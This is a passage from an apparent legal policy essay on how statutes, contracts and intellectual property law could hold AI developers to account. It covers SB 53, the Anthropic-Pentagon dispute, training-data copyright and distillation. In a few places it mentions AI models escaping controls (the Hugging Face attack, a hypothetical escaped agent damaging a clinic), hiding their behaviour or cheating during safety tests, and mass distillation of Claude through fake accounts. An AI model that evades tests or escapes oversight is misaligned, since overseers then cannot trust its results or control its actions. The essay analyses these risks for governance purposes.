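| Who can sue? | The victim | The FTC | The SEC or investors | The state attorney general |
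| Must the speaker have known? | Yes, or been reckless | No | Yes, or been reckless | No, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Must anyone have relied on it? | Yes | No | Only if investors sue | No |
| Must anyone have lost money? | Yes | No | Only if investors sue | No |

The penalties are weak. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation and applies them only to large developers, although the ban on false statements covers smaller ones too. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption late in the process. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of a $1 million penalty is an expected cost of $250,000. If a court treated the lie as one violation, a developer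 that gains $60,000 from each deceived hospital would expect to profit once it had deceived five.

After amendments in March 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act also bans false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to run the scheme, according to Davis Polk. That office may build up more expertise than an attorney general who brings occasional cases.

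The bipartisan federal draft that would override state AI laws would also raise penalties to $1 million per violation per day, according to Lau and colleagues. It would not override general consumer protection law, so California could still pursue OpenAI for misleading the public even if it could no longer enforce SB 53.

### The first disputes under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high". The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage, which the company didn't appear to have in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could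 also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability.

A court would have to decide what the framework meant before it could decide whether OpenAI broke it. If the court found the wording unclear, OpenAI might avoid liability because its reading was reasonable. The next developer to write a framework would then have a reason to keep it vague. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026.

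The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness in SB 53, which makes developers report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the attack. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that the escape qualifies, but OpenAI could dispute almost every part of that definition. The duty to publish test results didn't help, because it applies when a developer releases a model, and these models were experimental. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked legislators in August to extend monitoring to training and testing.

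The first page of California's November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The main advantage for the state is that a judge can use either of the cited laws to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The unfair competition law's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's cap, so the state would collect more under it only if the court counted a great many violations.

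### Who can check what a developer says?

The California Attorney General can issue subpoenas but alleges that OpenAI gave investigators mostly public material. Confidential registration would give officials some facts in advance, but they would still need a way to verify the filings.

Employees often know when a developer misstates its risks. SB 53 protects workers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. If a worker sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

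These protections don't cover a worker who goes to a newspaper, and according to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also offers no reward, whereas the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Such a reward might matter to a researcher who would give up valuable shares by leaving, but 30% of a $1 million penalty would be too small.

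Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the whistleblower rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Unlike other outsiders, an auditor can compare a developer's framework with its internal records. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did before its accounting fraud came to light in 2001.

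If models learn to hide their behaviour during tests, a developer may publish a false result in good faith, and it would rightly not be liable for fraud. Employees and auditors could not reveal the error because they would not know about it either, so finding it would require better tests.

### Does punishing falsehood reward silence?

A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk. The concern is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires, because a cautious lawyer would rather have an executive say nothing about extinction than defend an estimate of its probability in court. But the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk, and a $1 million penalty is unlikely to silence a large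 developer. The documents the law does require are more likely to be vague than silent about risk, so legislators could require them to include specific facts, such as which tests the developer ran and what score would stop a release.

More detailed requirements are more likely to conflict with the First Amendment, which protects companies against some compelled speech as well as censorship. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, states can also make sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation.

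A developer could argue that catastrophic AI risk is just as controversial. California would answer that SB 53 lets developers define dangerous abilities themselves and only requires them to describe what they do. A duty to publish test scores would probably survive a legal challenge for the same reason, but a duty to publish the probability of human extinction would be much harder to defend. Developers also object that disclosure destroys trade secrets, as xAI did when it sued over a separate California law on training data (PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). SB 53 avoids much of that conflict by letting developers redact trade secrets, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

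Because SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers, a company can comply with the law by adopting a weak plan and describing it honestly. The company can also replace a strict plan with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a customer, such as a government buying AI for its army, wants a promise that the developer can't change alone, it has to put that promise in a contract.

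## Can contracts bind AI developers to public ends?

A hospital, an army or a state government can use a contract to hold a developer to promises that no statute requires. Whether such a promise protects anyone else depends on who can enforce it and what a court will award.

### What makes a promise binding

American and English courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A developer's announcement that it will test every model for three months isn't a contract, because nobody gave anything in return. But if a hospital pays $100,000 for a year's use of a model and the developer promises in return to report security breaches within a day, the hospital can enforce that promise.

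The usual remedy for breach of contract is enough money to put the buyer where it would have been if the seller had kept its word. Suppose the developer backs out before the hospital has paid, and the cheapest equivalent model costs $130,000, which is $30,000 more than the contract price. The hospital can recover that difference. After a serious breach, it can also end the contract. A court may order the developer to do what it promised, but usually only when money would be an inadequate substitute.

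These remedies work badly when a promise is meant to protect someone outside the contract. Suppose the developer promises the hospital to keep its agents off other people's computers, and an agent then does $2 million of damage at a clinic. The developer has broken its promise, but the hospital can collect almost nothing because it has lost nothing. The clinic bore the loss but never signed the contract.

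### Why the clinic usually can't sue

The exception for people the parties meant to benefit is narrow. A widow can claim on her husband's life insurance even though only he and the insurer signed the policy, but someone who would merely have been better off if the parties had kept the contract has no claim.

Contracts with governments often raise this problem, because almost everybody benefits from them a little. In a 1928 case, a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants but failed to provide enough water during a fire that destroyed a warehouse. New York's highest court ruled against the warehouse's owner because the company had made its promise to the city and not to each resident. In 2011, the US Supreme Court ruled against a county whose clinics served the poor. Drug makers had agreed with the federal government to cap their prices for such clinics, but the Court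 held that only the government could enforce the agreements.

The parties to a contract can let outsiders enforce it by naming them, and a 1999 English statute expressly allows this. More often, companies add a clause denying outsiders any rights. One successful exception followed the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with trade unions that let the unions take a brand to arbitration. In 2018 one brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case. A state that buys AI services could likewise insist on a term letting victims of an escaped agent claim a fixed sum from the developer, although the developer would probably charge more.

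### Usage policies

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. It forms part of the customer's contract, so the developer can suspend an account or sue for breach. A customer cut off without grounds can sue, but standard terms usually give the developer wide discretion and limit its liability.

A developer seldom loses much money when a customer misuses its model, so the power to suspend the customer's access matters more than the right to damages. But suspension works only while the developer controls access. In 2024, news reports revealed that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama, a model that anyone could download. The licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to disable the researchers' copy.

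### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see what the defence department typed into Claude.

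The department used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to the policy. If officials had violated the policy, Anthropic could have complained to the platform companies and refused to supply its next model. An American under surveillance would have had no claim under the policy and would probably never have heard about the breach.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new clause that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or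 perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to buy while using the Act would treat it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the case for the designation emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

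A buyer who can't agree on terms normally goes elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the department find another supplier. Neither side sued for breach of contract. Anthropic's lawsuits challenge the penalties the government added, and it had to sue in two courts because the government had used two statutes.

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the older statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin found no real basis for fearing sabotage and held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department could still lawfully end its contracts with the company.

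On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader law from 2018, which the majority applied to any supplier that might "manipulate" its product so that it fails to work, even with good motives. The majority thought Anthropic met this test because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. They also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

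On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

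The government's supporters have a reasonable point about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it. An army can't plan an operation around software whose maker may object to the operation. But that is a reason to buy from someone else or to negotiate a guarantee of continued service. It doesn't justify making contractors drop Anthropic from non-military work. If refusing a term can get a company labeled a security risk, few developers will dare to ask the government for limits.

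The government can also change a whole market through its standard terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would override developers' own safety policies. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency's June revision dropped the broad licence and would require the government to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract for cause.

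### Promises to governments and the public

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 Britain signed memorandums with both companies that cover work with its AI Security Institute, but these are not legally binding. If a developer withholds a model from the British institute, the government can complain publicly or end the partnership, but it can't sue for access.

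A government could make such an agreement binding by paying for access or by making access a condition of a purchase. It would still have to choose a remedy, because the harm to an institute from receiving a model three weeks late is hard to measure. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but American courts will enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. A court order requiring the developer to give access would be more useful, provided the institute could get it before the model's release.

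Promises to the public are usually weaker still. In 2023 seven companies promised the White House to have their models tested before release. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. No customer or government paid for either promise. A court can sometimes compensate a person who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered for it, but a member of the public would struggle to show that. (A commitment can still mislead people, which brings in fraud and consumer law.)

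An AI developer may face few consequences for breaking a commitment, as OpenAI's example shows. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team broke up within a year, and Fortune reported that it had never received that share. A researcher who had left another job because of the promise might have had a claim for lost pay, but a judge would have been very unlikely to order OpenAI to provide the computing power.

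The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a better reason to keep their word. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that abandons the code still has to obey the act, and the European Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

### Promises about a company's mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given it about $38 million, sued in 2024 over its move towards a profit-making business. His first complaint relied on a "founding agreement" that he traced to emails and incorporation papers, because there was no single signed contract. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Musk later also argued that charitable trust law required the company to use his donations for their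 original purpose. In May 2026 a jury rejected the case, in which he sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

One donor's defeat doesn't free OpenAI from its mission, because state attorneys general can enforce a charity's purposes on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, used that power to bargain. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose its restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

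- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can demand precautions and stop the release of a model.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of major changes to how the company is governed.

These conditions are much firmer than a mission statement because officials with subpoena powers negotiated them and can go to court to enforce them, though a chatbot user can't. The safety committee also can't act on a danger until it knows about it, and OpenAI itself was slow to learn of the Hugging Face attack.

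### When the contract has no answer

No contract can cover every future event. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete, and Oliver Hart shared a Nobel prize in 2016 partly for studying who should decide what happens in situations a contract doesn't cover. He emphasised ownership, because the owner of an asset can use it in any way the contract doesn't rule out.

The Pentagon dispute was partly about this right to decide. Suppose an intelligence officer wants Claude to search commercially purchased phone location data for foreign spies. The data cover millions of Americans, but the purchase is legal. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department may go ahead. Under Anthropic's policy, the two sides would have to argue about whether the search counts as mass surveillance.

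The parties could renegotiate when a hard case came up, but that might be a terrible time to do it. A Pentagon official told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to request an exception. The official saw this as giving a company a role in approving operations. A better contract might have named an independent person to rule on exceptions, or allowed an emergency use and let the parties settle the dispute afterwards.

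Hadfield and Koh compare incomplete contracts with the instructions and rewards that developers use to train AI models. Like a contract, a reward can't cover every situation, so developers can't be sure what goal a trained model is pursuing. Unlike rewards, human contracts have courts to fill their gaps, and legislators could copy the courts' methods.

American law requires both sides to carry out a contract in good faith. If a developer promises to run "such tests as it considers appropriate", it can choose among serious tests but can't run a sham one. Legislators could likewise require developers to apply their own safety frameworks in good faith. This would prohibit deliberate evasion of a framework, but it wouldn't fix a framework that is weak to begin with.

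Courts also tend to read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. This rule would be particularly useful for safety frameworks. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework, the company called the framework's wording ambiguous. If legislators told judges to choose the stricter reasonable reading, developers would gain nothing from vague wording. Some might respond by promising less, so the statute would need to set minimum commitments.

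Default terms in a contract apply unless the parties choose something else. If a sales contract doesn't mention price, an American court can set a reasonable one. The law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a default should sometimes be unwelcome to the better-informed party, so that this party has to reveal information to avoid it. A statute could make developers pay for any loss caused by a flaw that a safety test had revealed, unless the contract disclosed the failed test. Developers would then have a strong reason to tell customers about failed tests.

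Default contract terms can't protect outsiders, because the parties can delete them. Suppose a default term requires a developer to monitor an agent that works for a hospital. The monitoring costs the developer $10,000 and prevents an average of $50,000 of damage to people outside the contract. The hospital gains nothing from it, so the two sides will drop the term and share the $10,000 they save. Legislators would have to make the term compulsory, and it would then be ordinary regulation written into a contract.

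### Who gets to bargain?

Contracts can be quick and detailed. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged drafts about autonomous weapons for three months, while Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute despite years of trying. A developer that has agreed to a term has less reason to fight it in court. A buyer can also try a new safeguard in one contract before anyone imposes it on an industry.

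But many customers never bargain. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the government. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI supplier met every federal requirement, even though it had bought the AI on click-through terms it couldn't negotiate. German courts can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses, but American courts do so less readily, and a small company has few other protections.

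The Pentagon was strong enough to negotiate, and it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI to the department hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. A restriction that only one developer insists on may move the work to another, and if all the developers refused the work together, they could face an antitrust suit for a boycott.

The public had no part in either company's negotiations. Anthropic could drop its ban on AI surveillance from its next contract without asking the people who support the ban. A statute against such surveillance would bind the department and every supplier. It would also exclude such surveillance from "all lawful uses" without anyone having to renegotiate a contract.

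## What can be borrowed from patent, copyright and trade secret law?

A patent or copyright binds everyone, unlike a contract, which binds only the people who sign it. Legislators grant these rights because they expect the public to get something back, such as new inventions or books. They could offer AI developers a similar bargain, giving a valuable right or protection to those that reveal more about their models or deal with dangers faster.

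### Patents and disclosure

An inventor gets a patent in five steps:

1. The inventor files an application that explains the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it.
2. An examiner checks that the invention is new, useful and not obvious.
3. The patent office publishes the application, normally 18 months after filing.
4. If the office grants the patent, the inventor can stop others from making, using or selling the invention until 20 years after filing.
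5. After that, anyone can use it.

Suppose a developer invents a training method that makes models better at programming but also better at noticing when someone is testing them. If the developer patented the method, university researchers could read the application, try the method on a small model and discover the side effect. More likely, the developer would keep the method as a trade secret, which the law protects for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection covers theft and breach of confidence, but rivals are free to discover the method independently.

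Developers have good reasons to prefer secrecy to patents. A company can't easily tell whether a rival is using its patented method inside the rival's data centre. A patent application would also reveal the method to competitors who are only months behind.

Hadfield blames this secrecy for much of what governments don't know about AI models. If one developer's model starts cheating on safety tests, an official can't find out whether other developers trained their models the same way.

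Publishing every training method would be a poor solution because it would also help people who want to build dangerous models. Since 1951 the American government has been able to order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. A bargain for frontier AI could likewise require developers to disclose information only to officials, as in Hadfield's proposed register.

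Legislators would have to state the terms of that disclosure in advance. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide research, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then reveals the secret. But a company that submits data to get a product registered, knowing how officials may use the data, isn't owed compensation when they use it that way.

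Deciding what developers should get in return is harder. A 20-year monopoly on a training method would be far too long when a model can fall behind within a year. Drug law offers a more modest reward. The maker of a new drug must give American regulators its trial results, and for five years makers of cheap copies generally can't rely on those results to get their own products approved. A developer that filed thorough safety tests could get a similar head start over rivals that built on its work. However, this protection is valuable to drug makers because nobody can sell a drug without approval. American AI developers don't need approval, so legislators would have to offer something else, such as preference in government purchasing or protection against copying.

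### What courts have decided about training

Copyright gives authors control over copying, but American law allows "fair use" without permission or payment. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

Two California judges ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the pirated books case, the judge sided with Anthropic only on the training. Two days later, Meta won a case brought by thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the judge found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed strong evidence that it had harmed their market, and they had none. But the law professor Contreras (2026) writes in a summary that training would usually not be fair use under this judge's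 reasoning, and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers did a poor job.

In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims in *Bartz*, covering 482,460 works. By that April, authors and publishers had filed claims for 91% of the works. They kept the right to sue over Claude's answers and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Several objectors have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

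Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. Copyright law lets judges and juries award "statutory damages", a sum within a fixed range, without proof of what the owner lost. The range goes up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic's theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. Legislators could allow statutory damages for AI accidents too. If an escaped AI agent got into a clinic's computers, the clinic could then claim, say, $10,000 without proving what the intrusion cost.

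Copyright law also gives benefits to owners who register their works. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books, but the settlement covered only those that their owners had registered with the Copyright Office by certain deadlines. An AI law could similarly reserve some legal benefits for developers that register their models.

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, and it ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence. The start-up had built a search tool for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. Ross's contractors turned headnotes into questions and paired them with passages from judgments to make about 25,000 training memos. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court found that copyright protected 2,243 headnotes and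 that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross never showed the headnotes to its customers, but it used them to build a substitute for Westlaw. It could have written its questions from ten million free judgments, but it used the headnotes because that was easier.

The court stressed that Ross's system did not generate text, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases about chatbots. The largest of these combines lawsuits against OpenAI by authors and newspapers, including the New York Times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that publishers in the case claim rights in 10.8 million works. The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on training. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, notes that the department treated training separately from any answers that might infringe. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia,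 similarly told the court that training was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The judge had not yet ruled by mid-November, when Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counted 56 briefs from outsiders.

A second large case concerns song lyrics. In October, the judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use claim, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which of Claude's outputs were in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

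Since 2019, EU rules have let companies copy works they can lawfully access for data analysis, unless the owner has opted out. In November 2025, a Munich court held that this exception did not protect OpenAI, because its models had memorised song lyrics and so contained unlawful copies.

### Paying a set fee for training data

If American courts decide that developers need permission, asking millions of owners one by one would be impractical. Copyright law has dealt with this problem before. Since 1909, musicians have been able to record other people's songs under a compulsory licence:

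1. A songwriter allows a first recording of a song to go on sale.
2. Anyone else who wants to record the song gives notice, and the songwriter can't refuse.
3. A panel of three federal judges sets the fee, which is now about 13 cents a copy for a song of ordinary length.
4. The new record's maker reports its sales and pays.

For AI, Congress could let developers train on any published work and have a panel set the fee. At a hypothetical $10 per work for each new model, training on the 10.8 million works in the OpenAI case would cost $108 million, which OpenAI could afford but a university could not. A fee of 1% of revenue would be fairer to newcomers. A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue would pay $600 million, or about $56 for each of those works, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would pay $50,000.

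Finding the owners would be expensive. The *Bartz* administrator expected to spend about $15 million on notifying and paying them, or $31 per book. That is about three times the hypothetical $10 fee. A permanent collecting society could do it more cheaply because it would keep its records from one year to the next.

Both sides in the OpenAI case have reasons to dislike a set fee. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, says that robust markets for training licences already exist. A set fee would take away its members' power to refuse or to bargain for more. The Justice Department argues that "paid licensing" would put American companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Congress could reduce that disadvantage by charging the fee to every company that sells AI in the United States, wherever it trained its models.

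Compulsory licences could make AI models safer if they covered safety inventions. A rarely used section of the Clean Air Act lets a court order a patent's owner to license it on reasonable terms if others need the invention to meet certain pollution standards. An AI statute could do the same for a patented way of detecting agents that have escaped from a test. The statute would achieve little if the developer kept the technique secret instead of patenting it, because nobody would know to ask for a licence.

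### A shield for developers that act on warnings

In 1998 Congress faced the question of whether a website should pay whenever one of its users posted a pirated film. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects websites from damages under a procedure called notice and takedown:

1. The website registers a contact for complaints and adopts a policy of banning repeat offenders.
2. A copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy.
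3. The website promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
4. The user can object in a counter-notice.
5. If the owner doesn't then sue, the website restores the material after 10 to 14 working days.

A website loses its legal protection from liability for users' copyright infringement if it knows about particular pirated material and leaves it up. It also has to enforce its own policy of cutting off repeat offenders. In 2018 an appeals court denied this protection to the internet provider Cox, which had disconnected repeat offenders and then routinely reconnected them.

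The takedown procedure is a poor fit for AI models even in copyright disputes. Midjourney, whose model makes pictures on request, argues that the film studios suing it could have used its takedown procedure, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But while a website can remove a pirated film by deleting it, deleting a picture doesn't stop Midjourney's model from drawing the same character for the next customer.

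Legislators could still adapt copyright's notice-and-takedown rule to dangerous flaws in AI models. If a researcher found a prompt that makes a model write working code to shut down hospital equipment, the researcher would send the evidence to the developer's registered contact. The developer would then have three days to fix the flaw, restrict the model or explain why the report is wrong, and an independent engineer would settle any disagreement. A developer that met the deadline wouldn't have to pay for harm the flaw caused before then.

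Such a shield would give developers a reason to welcome reports from outsiders. It would also give officials and rivals an alternative to extreme measures such as the worldwide suspension of Fable 5, which followed a report that its safeguards had failed.

However, the shield would leave people harmed before the flaw was reported without compensation. If criminals used the flaw to attack a hospital on Tuesday and the researcher reported it on Thursday, the hospital would get nothing. That is tolerable when the harm is a pirated film that stays online for a few days, but not when it is a disaster. A developer might also prefer not to look for flaws, since the shield would protect it until somebody complained. The DMCA has the same weakness, because it doesn't require websites to search for piracy. An AI version should therefore protect only developers that had already done required tests,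 and it should never cover catastrophic harm.

### The gap that distillation exposes

Developers routinely distil their own models, training a smaller and cheaper "student" on the answers of a stronger "teacher", but competitors can distil those models too. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fake accounts had held 16 million exchanges with Claude, apparently to train rival models. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a single account might not have looked unusual.

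In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) took up the complaint in a joint advisory, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of hiding behind resellers and shared subscriptions to get around American developers' terms of use.

Existing law gives American AI companies surprisingly little protection against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of theirs. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the difficulties with using trade secret and computer fraud law against it. Other branches of law also have gaps.

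| Law | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Copyright | American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes alone has no copyright. A model's abilities have none either. |
| Patents | The copier needs only the teacher's answers and doesn't have to use its patented training method. |
| Trade secrets | The developer must prove that particular answers gave the rival model its abilities. Honest reverse engineering is also legal. |
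| Contract | The customer may be a fake account, and the company behind it may be out of reach in China. |
| Computer fraud | American prosecutors can rarely bring suspects from abroad to court. |

Senator Adam Schiff's office calls distillation "essentially reverse-engineering" in its announcement of the antitrust exemption for developers, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering, so whether distillation breaks that law may depend on whether a court considers it improper to use fake accounts to get a model's answers.

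Developers are also in an awkward position. OpenAI defends its own training by saying that its models learn from other people's works without reproducing them, and DeepSeek could say the same about its use of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI can better distinguish the two cases by arguing that its customers agree to its terms, which the distillers evade by deception. The *Ross* decision gives that argument some support, because the court said that attempts by Ross's staff to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials counted against the company, if good faith still matters in fair use.

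Developers have asked Washington for help, and politicians have mostly responded with security measures. According to Huxiu, the House has passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign distillers. In November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, still urged its final passage, arguing that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes another bill that would have a federal agency write guidance on defences. China has threatened countermeasures. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop. A November report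 from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping supply the data that trains Chinese models.

Congress could instead create a new right, as it did for computer chips in 1984. Copyright and patents did little to protect chip layouts, so Congress gave designers ten years of protection against copying if they registered within two years of first selling the chip. Competitors could still take a chip apart to study it. An AI version might last two years and cover only large-scale copying. It would need an exception for safety researchers, who also question models in bulk. Most importantly, Congress could grant it only to developers that gave officials their training methods and test results. Developers might accept this trade because they badly want protection from distillation.

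### Could these rights protect the leaders instead of the public?

Intellectual property law exists to encourage people to create things, and owning every right in a dangerous model doesn't make it safer. Stronger rights could also help today's leading developers keep out competitors. *Federal Judge Approves Landmark $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* calls the $1.5 billion "close to a rounding error" for a company of Anthropic's size. It equals about eight days of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would bankrupt most start-ups. A right to block distillation would be worse for competition if it denied rivals a cheap way to catch up.

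New intellectual property rights don't always encourage creation. In 1996 the European Union gave the makers of databases 15 years of protection, hoping to build up the industry. When the European Commission reviewed the results in 2005, it couldn't show that the right had increased database production.

Legislators can copy patent law's bargain without copying a broad monopoly. Since 1997, American drug companies have been able to earn six more months of protection from competition by testing a medicine in children when regulators ask them to, even if the results are bad for sales. Patients and insurers pay more during those six months, but doctors learn which doses are safe for children. Legislators could likewise reward AI developers for running safety tests that officials choose. They could limit the harm to competition by keeping the reward short and basing any fees on revenue.

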